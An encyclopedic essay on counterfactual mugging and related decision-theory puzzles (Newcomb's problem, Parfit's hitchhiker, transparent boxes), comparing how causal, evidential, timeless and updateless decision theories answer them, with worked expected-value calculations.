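# Counterfactual Mugging: Can a Gain That Never Happened Justify a Real Loss?

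## The coin toss, the payment and the question

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything about its situation. Vladimir Nesov published it on the rationality forum LessWrong in March 2009. After a coin toss, an agent can make a small payment that will bring it no benefit. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received a large reward for being willing to pay. People who have thought hard about the case still disagree about whether to pay. Paying has the higher expected value when the agent plans before the toss, but once it takes the result into account, it has reason to refuse.

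In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that a being called Omega comes to you. Omega, a stock character in such puzzles, is honest and predicts people's choices very reliably. It says that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and so it is asking you for $100. Your answer will change nothing except whether you lose the $100. Omega then explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have predicted how you would respond to this request after tails, and given you $10,000 if you would have paid.

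Paying looks absurd after the coin has landed, because you will never receive the $10,000. Nesov instead asks the reader to consider the moment before the toss, when heads and tails were equally likely, and to compare someone who would pay with someone who would not.

| What you would do if asked | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

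The figure in the top row is the average of the two results, each weighted by its probability:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The exact sums do not matter much. Before the toss, with a fair coin and a perfect predictor, the expected value of being a payer is half the difference between the reward and the $100 demand, so it is positive for any reward above $100. Once the coin lands tails, you can no longer get the reward, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Refusing is now the better option, although the deal and your preferences are the same and you have only learned how the coin fell.

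Nesov ends by asking whether giving up the money for "no real benefit from it, only counterfactual benefit" is "an example of winning". "Winning" alludes to a LessWrong slogan, "rationalists should win", which means roughly that a way of deciding is rational only if people who use it tend to get what they want. LessWrong's reference entry on the case notes that the slogan could be read as advice to refuse, since you already know that heads did not happen. But by the calculation above, a refuser had worse prospects before the toss, so the slogan does not settle the matter.

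### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov wrote the case to rule out most of the loopholes many readers look for, in which paying benefits you after all or Omega's story is false.

The problem assumes, among other things, that Omega is honest. A stranger who asked you for $100 because of a coin toss you never saw would be a swindler, and you would be right to refuse. One reader made this point, by accident or as a joke, by posting the demand in the comment thread under Omega's name and asking everyone there for $100. Another replied that the message had left out any sufficient reason to believe it. In Nesov's case you do have sufficient reason to believe Omega, which did toss the coin and would have paid.

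You will also never meet Omega again, so paying can't be justified as an ordinary investment. If the game went on for many rounds, paying $100 now might help to bring in $10,000 later. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* said that the whole decision depended on whether the game was repeated, and compared paying in a repeated game to buying a financial instrument that rises in value.

The third restriction is that you could not have precommitted, meaning bound yourself in advance to an act you might later prefer not to perform. In Nesov's story, you first hear of the game when Omega tells you the result. Nesov describes how precommitment could work if you knew earlier. You sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. Once tails comes up, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so it isn't puzzling that you pay. According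 to LessWrong's entry, people generally agree that anyone who can precommit should do so, and disagree only about what to do if you did not.

The oddest stipulation comes in a postscript and concerns quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum event with two possible results produces both of them, in different branches of a single reality. If Omega's coin worked like that, then in about half of those branches a real version of you would be collecting $10,000, and your $100 would look like a contribution to a scheme from which real people benefit. Nesov therefore assumes a deterministic coin that lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches, and tells the reader to disregard the remainder. (Writers on the case also use "branch" more loosely, for any way events could have gone, such as the coin landing heads. Only one branch in this sense is actual.)

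With a deterministic coin, the 50% in the calculation can only describe your ignorance. A commenter on the post accepts this and adds that the coin needs even odds only from your point of view, so Omega might even say that it will toss the coin in a thousand years and has already foreseen tails. A reply adds that Omega must have decided to offer the bet without regard to what it knew about the coin. If Omega approached people only when it knew it would collect, payers would lose $100 every time and the expected gain of $4,950 would not exist.

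The problem doesn't require perfect prediction, as several commenters noticed. Suppose Omega is right with probability *r* about payers and refusers alike. A payer's expected gain is then 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 − $50. A refuser's is 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × $10,000, since Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. The payer does better whenever *r* is above 0.505, which is barely better than guessing.

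One reader offered an everyday story that shows how much these conditions matter. A company sells 100 tickets at $100 each for a single prize of $10,000. Two tickets remain, neither seller nor buyer knows which one wins, and you are out when the company's van reaches your house. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money and picks the loser. Should you pay him back? Some of those who replied thought so, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed to two differences from Nesov's case. You will go on living next to Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in the friendship. Also, nothing in the story makes Bob's decision to hand over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one. Omega's payment does depend on what you would have done, and you have no friendship with Omega to protect, so whatever makes it seem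 right to repay Bob may not apply to Omega.

### Where the case came from

Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley, seems to have thought of the problem before Nesov. A comment under the post quotes a 2007 report of his version by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. In it, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin to exactly those travellers who would have given a beggar the penny. Von Korff arrived at this from a general rule that you should plan all your future decisions now, so that they maximise expected utility as you judge it now, and then stick to the plan. Under this rule, the traveller gives the penny. Easwaran found this very odd behaviour for a self-interested person, but granted that it looked like the best overall plan before the meeting. Because the traveller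 meets someone every day, however, giving the penny could still be justified by appeal to future meetings, which Nesov's version rules out by having only one.

LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* page lists 299 comments on the 2009 post. A follow-up that July, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, called it the biggest hornet's nest its author had seen on the site. That month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, included the case in a list of problems that his own decision theory could not solve.

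Later writers found versions without a mysterious benefactor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low and may show it to the other player. She does badly if that player becomes confident that her card is high, so when she draws a low card she would like to show it. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. Hiding a low card therefore makes her worse off now, for a benefit she would have received only if she had drawn a high one. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong's entry, Scott Garrabrant, who devised a version of the game, prefers it because Nesov's case feels like a trick, whereas here the player sets up the situation for a purpose of her own.

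### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Omega and much of the argument about it came from an older puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nesov's post links to Yudkowsky's retelling, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Omega sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. In Yudkowsky's telling, Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

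The puzzle became famous because it separates two ways of spelling out the advice to do what has the best expected result. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes each as a single formula. Let *A* be the act and *U* the utility of the outcome, a number for how good it is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act *a* with the highest value of

E(*U* | *A* = *a*)

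which is the utility you should expect on learning that you have done *a*. It is the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the highest value of

E(*U*(*a*))

where *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result if something outside the situation set your act to *a* and left alone everything the act does not cause. Sjölander's running example is a gene that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking is then bad news about your genes, and that counts against it in the first formula. In the second it does not, because making someone smoke would leave the genes as they were. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, brings out how close the theories are. Both multiply the utility of each possible world by a probability that depends on the act, and add up the results. They differ only in how the act is allowed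 to shift the probabilities.

In Newcomb's problem this small difference is worth a lot of money. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates the expected values for a predictor who is right with probability *R*. Under EDT, one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, these come to $900,000 and $101,000, and one box is worth more for any *R* above 0.5005. CDT recommends taking both boxes because Omega has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. Whatever probability you give to the million being there, your choice cannot change it, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

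Neal also stipulates a single episode, for much the same reason as Nesov, which is to remove any motive to build a reputation with the predictor. But in Newcomb's problem you choose without knowing what is in the opaque box. Neal observes that if both boxes were transparent, advocates of EDT and CDT would widely agree on taking both. Counterfactual mugging resembles the transparent version because you already know the coin landed tails when you choose. Paying would still be excellent evidence that Omega predicted you would pay, but after tails that prediction earns you nothing. The evidential argument for one-boxing therefore doesn't support paying, and EDT and CDT, applied in the usual way, both recommend refusing.

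### Prior, updating and policy

"Applied in the usual way" means applied after updating. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before learning some piece of evidence. Updating is the revision of those probabilities once the evidence is in, and the standard rule for it, conditionalisation, sets the new probability of a hypothesis *H* on evidence *E* to

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*)

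Before the toss, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. The coin can't land both ways, so once you learn that it landed tails, the probability of heads is 0 / 0.5 = 0, and the $10,000 no longer affects the calculation. One commenter who refused to pay said that the bet would have been acceptable while the chances were even, but that they are now 1 and 0.

The $4,950 is the expected advantage of a policy, not of a single act. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Meacham has a more exact counterpart, the "comprehensive strategy", which maps every decision problem an agent could face to one of the acts available in it. Nesov's case gives you a choice only after tails, so there are two policies to compare, paying if asked and refusing if asked. Paying if asked is better by $4,950 under the prior, but once you update on tails, the act it prescribes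 is worse by $100. An agent is called updateless if it still compares policies by the prior when it knows how the coin fell.

It is unclear whose prior this is, because you heard about the game and the result together and never stood before the toss knowing the game and expecting even odds. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. One commenter on Nesov's post had run into the same problem while defending payment. The commenter proposed doing whatever your past self would have precommitted to "given perfect knowledge", until it became clear that perfect knowledge would include how the coin was going to land. Meacham discusses strategies that an agent evaluates by its initial probabilities. He considers taking these to be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but finds that choice arbitrary and prefers what he calls "ur-priors", the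 probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence.

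## What causal, evidential and timeless theories answer

Nesov's case is one of several in which a predictor rewards people who would later give something up. In two older cases, Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you already have the reward when you decide whether to give something up, whereas in counterfactual mugging you do not have it and never will. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money in all three cases. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) gives a different answer in the older cases than in Nesov's.

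### Parfit's hitchhiker

The hitchhiker problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give exact figures in *Functional Decision Theory*. You are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. She drives you to the city, and you have to decide whether to pay her.

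When you choose, you know that you are alive and that the driver believed you. You, the actual person now standing near the cash machine, gained from her belief.

CDT looks at what paying would cause. It can't cause the rescue, which is over, so paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. EDT gives the same figures:

E(*U* | pay, in the city) = −$1,000

E(*U* | refuse, in the city) = $0

In the desert, learning that you were going to pay would have been good news, because it would have meant that the driver was likely to believe you. In the city you already know that she believed you, so you would learn only that you are $1,000 poorer if you paid.

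This reasoning is fatal to people who can foresee it. If you know in the desert that you will refuse in the city, you can't honestly promise to pay. In July 2009 Yudkowsky told the story in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* with a driver who is expert at reading faces. The traveller says yes, the driver says "You're lying" and drives away. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, someone who would pay has an expected loss in the desert of

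0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

and someone who would refuse has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Many people think that paying is the rational thing to do, even after they have reached the city.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the next case to Gary Drescher. Boxes A and B are both transparent. Box A holds $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would leave box A behind on seeing both full. You see that both are full.

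The words "on seeing both boxes full" rule out a case in which Omega cannot predict correctly. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider an Omega that predicts only whether you will take one box. Someone who takes one box only when the million is missing would make any such prediction false. Omega avoids this problem if it predicts what you would do in one specified situation, such as seeing both boxes full. Nesov's Omega also does this when it predicts how you would respond to a request for $100 after tails.

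Here too the benefit goes to an actual person, since the million is in front of you. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and can't empty box B. EDT agrees, because you can see what Omega predicted and your choice is no longer evidence about it. (This needs a predictor that sometimes errs. If Omega were infallible, a full box B would give you probability zero of taking both, and you can't condition on an event to which you give probability zero.)

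As in the desert, people who reason this way seldom get the chance to profit from it. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the average winnings when Omega is right 99% of the time. Someone who would take both boxes even on seeing the million nearly always finds box B empty, and averages $11,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million averages $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing inside box B, although a rational person should normally be glad to have free information.

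Yudkowsky and Soares regard Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker's story as equivalent. In each, a predictor gives you something worth $1,000,000 if it expects you to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet they say most people would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and many of the same people would pay the driver. They suggest that the usual telling of Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money you would leave behind, while the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death in the desert, and that cheating someone who saved your life feels wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. If so, the intuition that you should pay the driver comes partly from gratitude and is weak evidence about what a purely self-interested person should do.

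People sometimes carry their reasoning over between cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that few of the undergraduates in his class who took one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem did so for evidential reasons. Their argument was about committing yourself to one box, and after some discussion many of them agreed that it also applied to transparent boxes. EDT provides no such reason to take one box once you can see the money.

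### Omega's request, before and after you see the coin

In counterfactual mugging, you know that the coin landed tails. Being a payer would have benefited the version of you who got heads, but that version doesn't exist.

The driver also differs from Omega in whom she selects. She rescues almost nobody who would refuse to pay her, so if half of all travellers would pay, 99% of those who reach the city would. Finding yourself in the city is therefore strong evidence that you would pay. Omega asks everyone for $100 after tails, so if half of all people would pay, so would half of those it asks, and being asked is no evidence of what you would do.

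CDT and EDT both recommend refusing Omega, but for different reasons, and they disagree in a slightly different version of the case. Suppose the coin has landed but is still hidden under Omega's hand. Omega has already made its prediction, and if the coin landed heads and Omega expected you to agree, it has already put $10,000 in your bank account. You must now say whether you will hand over $100 if the coin shows tails.

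With the coin covered, the choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Agreeing is excellent evidence that Omega predicted you would agree. If Omega is always right, EDT values agreeing at $4,950 and refusing at $0, so it recommends agreeing. For CDT, let *p* be your probability that Omega predicted agreement. Agreeing is worth 0.5 × *p* × $10,000 − $50 and refusing is worth 0.5 × *p* × $10,000. Refusing is better by $50 whatever *p* is, because you can't affect what is already in the account.

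Now suppose Omega lifts its hand and shows tails. CDT still recommends refusing, which is now better than agreeing by $100 instead of $50. EDT switches from agreeing to refusing, because a prediction that you would agree earns you nothing after tails. A follower of EDT would therefore do better to answer before looking at the coin, much as she would do better wearing a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes.

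### Why timeless decision theory pays the driver

Yudkowsky summarised timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in August 2009. Its core rule is to treat your decision as the result of an abstract computation, and to choose as if you determined that result both in yourself and in anything else that runs or simulates the same computation.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each working out 123 × 456. You know exactly how both are built and set up, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before a signal could have passed between them. An ordinary causal diagram can't explain this inference, because it implies that once you know all the physical causes, seeing one display shouldn't change what you expect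 from the other. He therefore adds a node for the result of the computation, and both displays depend on it.

He treats a decision in the same way, as the result of a computation. A good predictor has in effect worked out the same result, so its prediction depends on the same node. TDT picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *U*(*o*) × P(*C* = *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe)

where *C* is the output of your decision computation, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and the arrow means "if *C* were *a*, then *o* would result". To evaluate an action, you set *C* to that action, change everything that depends on *C*, and leave the rest alone.

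In the hitchhiker case with a driver who is never wrong, you are in the city and set *C* to "refuse". The driver's judgement of you depends on *C*, so it changes too, and in this imagined course of events she leaves you in the desert. Refusing is therefore worth −$1,000,000 and paying −$1,000. Already being in the city doesn't change these values, because your being there also depends on *C*. With transparent boxes, setting *C* to "take both" empties box B and leaves you with $1,000, while "take one" leaves you with $1,000,000.

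In counterfactual mugging, setting *C* to "pay" would change any prediction Omega made about you to match. But the coin does not depend on *C*, and you have updated on the result, so it stays tails whichever action you consider. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so TDT recommends refusing.

| Case | What you know when you choose | Who gets the benefit | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
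| Parfit's hitchhiker | You are safe in the city | You, actually | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes are full | You, actually | Take both | Take both | Take only box B |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | You after heads, who is not actual | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The TDT column is less certain than the others because Yudkowsky's formula does not specify how an agent should handle what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues define a theory that, like TDT, lets predictions depend on the agent's decision, but that holds every observation fixed while comparing acts. On this theory you must treat box B as full whatever you do, so you take both boxes. TDT gives the table's answers for the two older cases only if imagining a different decision can include imagining that you saw something different.

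People who knew timeless decision theory (TDT) well disagreed about whether it pays Omega. In the 2010 LessWrong thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one reply said that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov had claimed it could be set up by hand to pay but others doubted this. A commenter in another thread, *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, wrote that a suitable diagram could make a TDT agent pay, but that the theory doesn't naturally lead to paying. When someone asked to see the diagram, a reply said it would have to include the counterfactual world because the agent cares about it, not because it is real. That amounts to assuming what the payer was supposed to prove. LessWrong's entry on *timeless decision theory* lists the hitchhiker as a case in which TDT wins and counterfactual mugging as one in which it does not.

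Yudkowsky wanted the answer to Omega's request to be "Yes". In a July 2009 post, he retold Nesov's case with larger sums and called paying the only reflectively consistent answer. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to change its own way of deciding. He argued that someone who expected many such offers would want to become a person who pays. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." By the time Omega asks, he already knows how the coin fell. He seemed to want to decide as if he did not know, and then to act on that decision although he did. He wrote that this was easy to say informally, but that he had no general algorithm for it.

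A limit of TDT described in the same post helps explain the trouble. The theory works only when another agent's behaviour depends on your choice in that particular case. The driver's behaviour depends on what you do after she has rescued you, whereas Omega's payment after heads depends on what you would do after tails, when that payment is no longer possible. Within a month, Yudkowsky thought Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved the problem with updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates the choice using the odds before the toss.

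### The objection that paying has no actual benefit

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that the deal was good before the toss, and that being a refuser would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. She denies only that this matters now that the coin has landed tails, so repeating the point about the $10,000 doesn't answer her.

She can also agree that she would have bound herself to pay if she had heard about the game in time. But she heard about it too late to bind herself, so the payer has to explain why she should act as though she had.

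The explanation is easy in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you have made no promise beforehand, but you take only the opaque box, as someone who had precommitted would. Omega predicts reliably, so the box contains $1,000,000. Your choice shows you that you were already committed in the only sense that mattered to Omega.

After tails, this works in reverse. If you act as if you were not committed, you find out that you were not, and you keep $100 that a committed person would have lost. Your lack of commitment would have left you worse off only if the coin had landed heads.

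The refuser can also appeal to the slogan about winning. In defending one-boxing, Yudkowsky argued that if following a principle means taking both boxes and ending up poor, you can drop the principle and take one. She can say the same about the principle of sticking to the plan that looked best before the toss. Following it now would cost her $100, so she can drop it and keep the money.

If you care about the person you would have been if the coin had landed heads, paying may be right for you, but only because of what you happen to value. It seems an agent could care only about what actually happens and still be perfectly consistent. To fully answer the objection, the payer would have to show that such an agent makes a mistake, on its own terms, by refusing.

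Doubt about the argument might be enough to make a refuser pay. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the payer is right. Paying is worth $4,950 if the payer is right and costs $100 if not, so she weighs an expected gain of $99 against an expected loss of $98, and paying is better by $1. This might be sensible advice for someone who really met Omega, but it doesn't show who is right. The calculation also adds a gain measured before the toss to a loss measured after it, and a refuser may not agree that the two can be added.

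The objection has less force against paying the driver. A traveller who refuses in the city also finds out that she was not committed, and also keeps her money. But only one refuser in a hundred reaches the city, while half of all refusers meet Omega after tails, however well Omega predicts. And the traveller who pays has actually benefited from being someone who pays, because otherwise she would almost certainly be dead. So you can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

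### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He uses the term "all-upside updatelessness" for cases where an agent that reasons updatelessly does better in the very situation it is in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can work out what the predictor has done. If it does so and then treats the prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, but the predictor expected this and left the opaque box empty. An agent that ignores what it could work out about the prediction and takes one box itself receives the million.

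Demski calls counterfactual mugging a case of mixed-upside updatelessness. The gain goes to another possible self, one that the self who pays no longer believes is real. He adds that whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on one's prior.

A commenter on the post doubted that the gains go to different people in the two kinds of case. The commenter thought that they go to other possible selves in both, and that the cases differ in whether a different choice would mean your present situation never arose. It would in Agent Simulates Predictor, but in counterfactual mugging you end up in that situation after tails whatever you do. A reply accepted this and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, a commitment rules out some possible courses of events and the change is definitely for the better, while in a mixed-upside case the commitment is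 a gamble.

The commenter's version fits the hitchhiker case better than Demski's own wording, since it's hard to persuade someone already in the city that paying makes her better off. With a driver who is never wrong, payers lose $1,000 and refusers die, so being a payer is better regardless of any probabilities. With Omega, being a payer is better by $10,000 after heads and worse by $100 after tails, so it matters how likely heads was. If the chance of heads had been below about 1%, being a payer would have been a bad bet even before the toss.

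Demski points out that some decision theories handle all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones. TDT, as interpreted in the table, seems to be one of them. He thinks any natural theory that recommends paying Omega will probably also get the all-upside cases right. He suspects that the two kinds of case need different mechanisms, with firm guarantees for all-upside cases and "messiness and compromise" for mixed-upside ones.

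One commenter objected that an agent able to change itself would not keep a decision theory under which it refuses to pay Omega. If someone offered today to turn it into an agent that would pay Omega tomorrow, accepting would maximize its expected utility as ordinarily calculated. This is a strong argument about what kind of agent to become before the toss, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if it made no such change and the coin has landed tails.

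### Meeting Omega again

All these answers depend on the meeting happening only once. According to LessWrong's older wiki page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, both TDT and CDT seem to favour paying if the problem keeps coming up, because paying improves your chance of getting $10,000 in the next round.

For CDT this is true only if paying now affects what happens later. Suppose that Omega never again deals with anyone who has refused, and that after each meeting there is a probability *d* of another. Each later meeting is worth $4,950 on average to someone who goes on paying, so together they are worth

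$4,950 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

This is more than $100 whenever *d* is above about 0.02, so a chance of about 2% of meeting Omega again is enough to make paying worthwhile, and the benefit goes to the actual you.

The argument for CDT fails, however, if you know which meeting will be the last. A follower of CDT refuses to pay at that meeting. Omega foresees this and would pay nothing there after heads, so you have no reason to protect your record at the meeting before it, and the same holds for each earlier meeting.

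Suppose instead that Omega ignores your record and predicts your choice afresh each time, and that paying today has no effect on what you do later. CDT then recommends refusing at every meeting. EDT may recommend paying, because paying today is evidence that you would pay next time and that Omega will predict this. If one more meeting is certain, EDT favors paying today when that evidence raises the probability that you would pay next time by more than about two percentage points. Under TDT, if you run the same computation at both meetings, its output determines both choices. Paying then costs $100 now and is worth an expected $4,950 at the next meeting, a net gain of $4,850.

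Yudkowsky made a different argument about repetition, that an agent who expected many such offers would change itself into one that pays. But it could make that change after refusing the present request. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, by CDT's own standards, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any that have already begun. So a follower of CDT who has just lost the toss could keep the $100 and become a payer afterwards, provided that Omega doesn't hold the refusal against her.

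According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has also argued that most people answer "Yes" if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. Similarly, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* who was considering a version with much higher stakes felt much less uncomfortable going along with Omega after imagining a world where Omega had long kept its promises and other people faced similar choices. But in such a world you have good evidence that Omega pays, you may well meet it again, and other people may hear what you did. Any of these could make paying worthwhile for the actual you, so people who say "Yes" there may still have no reason to pay in Nesov's case, where you meet Omega only once.

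## Choosing a policy from the prior

In July 2009 Yudkowsky knew what answer he wanted to give Omega, but he had no algorithm that produced it. Wei Dai published one on LessWrong that August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post does not use the name updateless decision theory (UDT), which came later. A UDT agent compares whole policies instead of single acts, using the probabilities it had before it learned anything about the coin.

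### The procedure

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in a compact form. Write *f* for a policy, *E* for a complete course of events and *U*(*E*) for how good that course of events is. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that events go that way if the agent follows *f*. The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where the sum runs over every course of events that was possible at the outset. The agent goes through four steps:

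1. List the policies open to the agent.
2. Work out EU(*f*) for each policy, using the prior.
3. Choose the policy with the highest value.
4. Do what that policy prescribes for the observation actually made.

The agent does not use what it has seen until step 4. If it remembers which policy was best, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

In Nesov's case, you face a decision only when Omega asks you to pay after tails, so you list two policies, paying if asked and refusing. Heads and tails each have probability 0.5 under either policy, so step 2 gives the same expected values as Nesov's calculation for the moment before the toss, $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. Step 3 therefore selects paying. At step 4, you observe that the coin landed tails, look up what the policy prescribes, and pay.

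A comment under Dai's post presents much the same idea in the form of a lookup table. If an AI's creator had enough time to write down the best output for every input the AI might receive, the AI would only have to look up its current input. A creator who wrote the table before any coin toss would put "give $100" beside Omega's request. Another reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory.

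Nobody could write such a table for a real agent, which keeps thinking of new possibilities. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a serious limit on UDT, because UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Nesov's case is small enough that this limit does not matter.

### What becomes of the evidence

An agent that never updates can still use what it learns, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and usually the best one does. Dai's post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been removed. An agent that updated after each draw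 would state the same probabilities.

The two methods agree here for a reason that also explains why they disagree about Omega. Suppose that what you get after each observation *o* depends only on what your policy prescribes for *o*. The value of a policy then splits into separate terms:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*o*) × E(*U* | *o*, *f*(*o*))

You can maximise this sum one term at a time. For each observation you pick the act with the highest expected utility given that observation, which is what an updating agent does anyway.

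The value of a policy in counterfactual mugging does not split up like this:

EU(*f*) = 0.5 × (your gain after heads if you would do *f*(tails)) + 0.5 × (your gain after tails if you do *f*(tails))

Both terms depend on what you would do after tails. An agent that updates on tails drops the heads term and maximises only the tails term, so it refuses to pay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the case for paying in the same way: your decision affects both the heads and tails universes, which have equal weight, and finding out that you are in the tails universe changes nothing.

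That explains clearly what the theory does, but it doesn't answer the refuser's objection. The formula makes the payer's position exact and general, but its defenders still have to argue for keeping the prior.

### How accurate Omega has to be

With the rule in this form, it's easy to vary the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that Omega asks you to pay, *c* the payment and *B* the reward. Suppose Omega predicts payers and refusers alike with accuracy *q*. The policy of paying is worth

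(1 − *p*)*qB* − *pc*

and the policy of refusing is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*B*

Paying is the better policy when

(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)*B* > *pc*

The factor 2*q* − 1 is the difference between a payer's chance of a reward after heads and a refuser's. It is zero when Omega only guesses, and there is then nothing to be said for paying. Solving for *q* gives the accuracy that Omega needs:

*q* > 1/2 + *pc* / (2(1 − *p*)*B*)

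For a fair coin, $100 and $10,000, this gives the same 0.505 as before. Other values can be much more demanding.

| Chance that Omega asks | Payment | Reward | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $10,000 | 50.5% |
| 90% | $100 | $10,000 | 54.5% |
| 98% | $100 | $10,000 | 74.5% |
| 99% | $100 | $10,000 | 99.5% |
| 50% | $100 | $200 | 75% |

If the chance of a request is above about 99.01%, paying isn't worthwhile even with a perfect predictor. All these figures treat each dollar as equally valuable. For someone who values their last $100 more than other dollars, *c* and *B* should stand for utilities instead of dollars.

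Omega need not predict payers and refusers equally well. Dai's post says only that choosing to pay has to make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". The necessary margin is *pc* / ((1 − *p*)*B*), which is one percentage point for the standard amounts. If, after heads, Omega rewards 30% of payers and 28% of refusers, it barely distinguishes the two groups, but by this rule you should still pay. You should refuse if it rewards 99% of both groups, even though it is then right about 99% of payers.

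### Alice's card

*Embedded Agency* gives exact payoffs for its card-game version of counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *b* that the card is high. Alice loses *b*² dollars. Bob loses *b*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *b*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play only once, and Bob is in another room where he can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

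Alice has two possible observations and two possible acts, so there are four policies on her list. If Bob knows which one she follows, they cost her these amounts:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

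If she always hides the card, Bob learns nothing and says 1/2, so she loses (1/2)² = $0.25. Under every other policy, he can tell which card she has, whether or not she shows it. The best policy is therefore to hide the card whichever one she has.

If Alice sees a low card and decides after updating on it, she shows it and saves $0.25. But Bob knows she decides this way, so when she hides a high card, he says 1 and she loses $1.

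The low card corresponds to tails. Alice gives up $0.25 by hiding it, but a policy of hiding low cards would have saved her $0.75 if the card had been high. Before the draw, that policy is worth 0.5 × $0.75 − 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.25, which is the difference between the expected losses in the table.

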